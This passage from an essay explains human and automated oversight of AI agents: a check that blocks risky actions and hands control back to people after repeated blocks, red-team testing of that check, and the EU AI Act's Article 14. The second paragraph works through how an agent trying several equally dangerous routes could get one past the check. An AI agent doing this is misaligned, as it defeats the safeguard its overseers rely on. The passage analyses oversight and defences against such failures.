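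When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person to approve each action. The person therefore takes over when something unusual is happening, after a period of not following the details, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

Trying another route can also give a dangerous action more than one chance to get past the check. If an agent tried three equally dangerous routes, and the check had an independent 11 per cent chance of missing each, at least one would get through about 30 per cent of the time. This example is pessimistic because, in the company's experience, the agent usually finds a safe alternative.

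Automated checks have one large advantage over human checkers: testers can run thousands of planted failures past them, which would tire a person and could damage their trust. After Apollo Research attacked one such check and Anthropic strengthened it, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The results showed two changes that nobody would have noticed by watching the check in daily use. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught.

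With repeated testing of this kind, the regress can stop at a person who reads test results every few weeks, which suits human attention much better than watching a screen. But testers can plant only the failures they think of, so somebody still has to investigate surprises from real use.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be enabled to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

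These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

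Awareness of automation bias is a weak target for such a law. Skitka's students knew that their aid was imperfect, and even underestimated it, but missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce. An employer could explain automation bias to its staff in an hour and still leave them with too many cases to check, no independent evidence and a manager who complains about delays.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Working separately keeps them from relying on each other, as members of the two-person crews could, but they still start from the match that the system proposed.

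Article 14 sets no minimum share of a system's mistakes that overseers must catch. It also does not require employers to measure that share, and it prescribes no test for doing so. The Act does require providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure does not account for human oversight. Suppose two employers use the same recruitment system, which makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 applications. If one employer's staff catch 5 per cent of the mistakes and the other's catch 80 per cent, the first employer wrongly treats about 48 applicants and the second 10.
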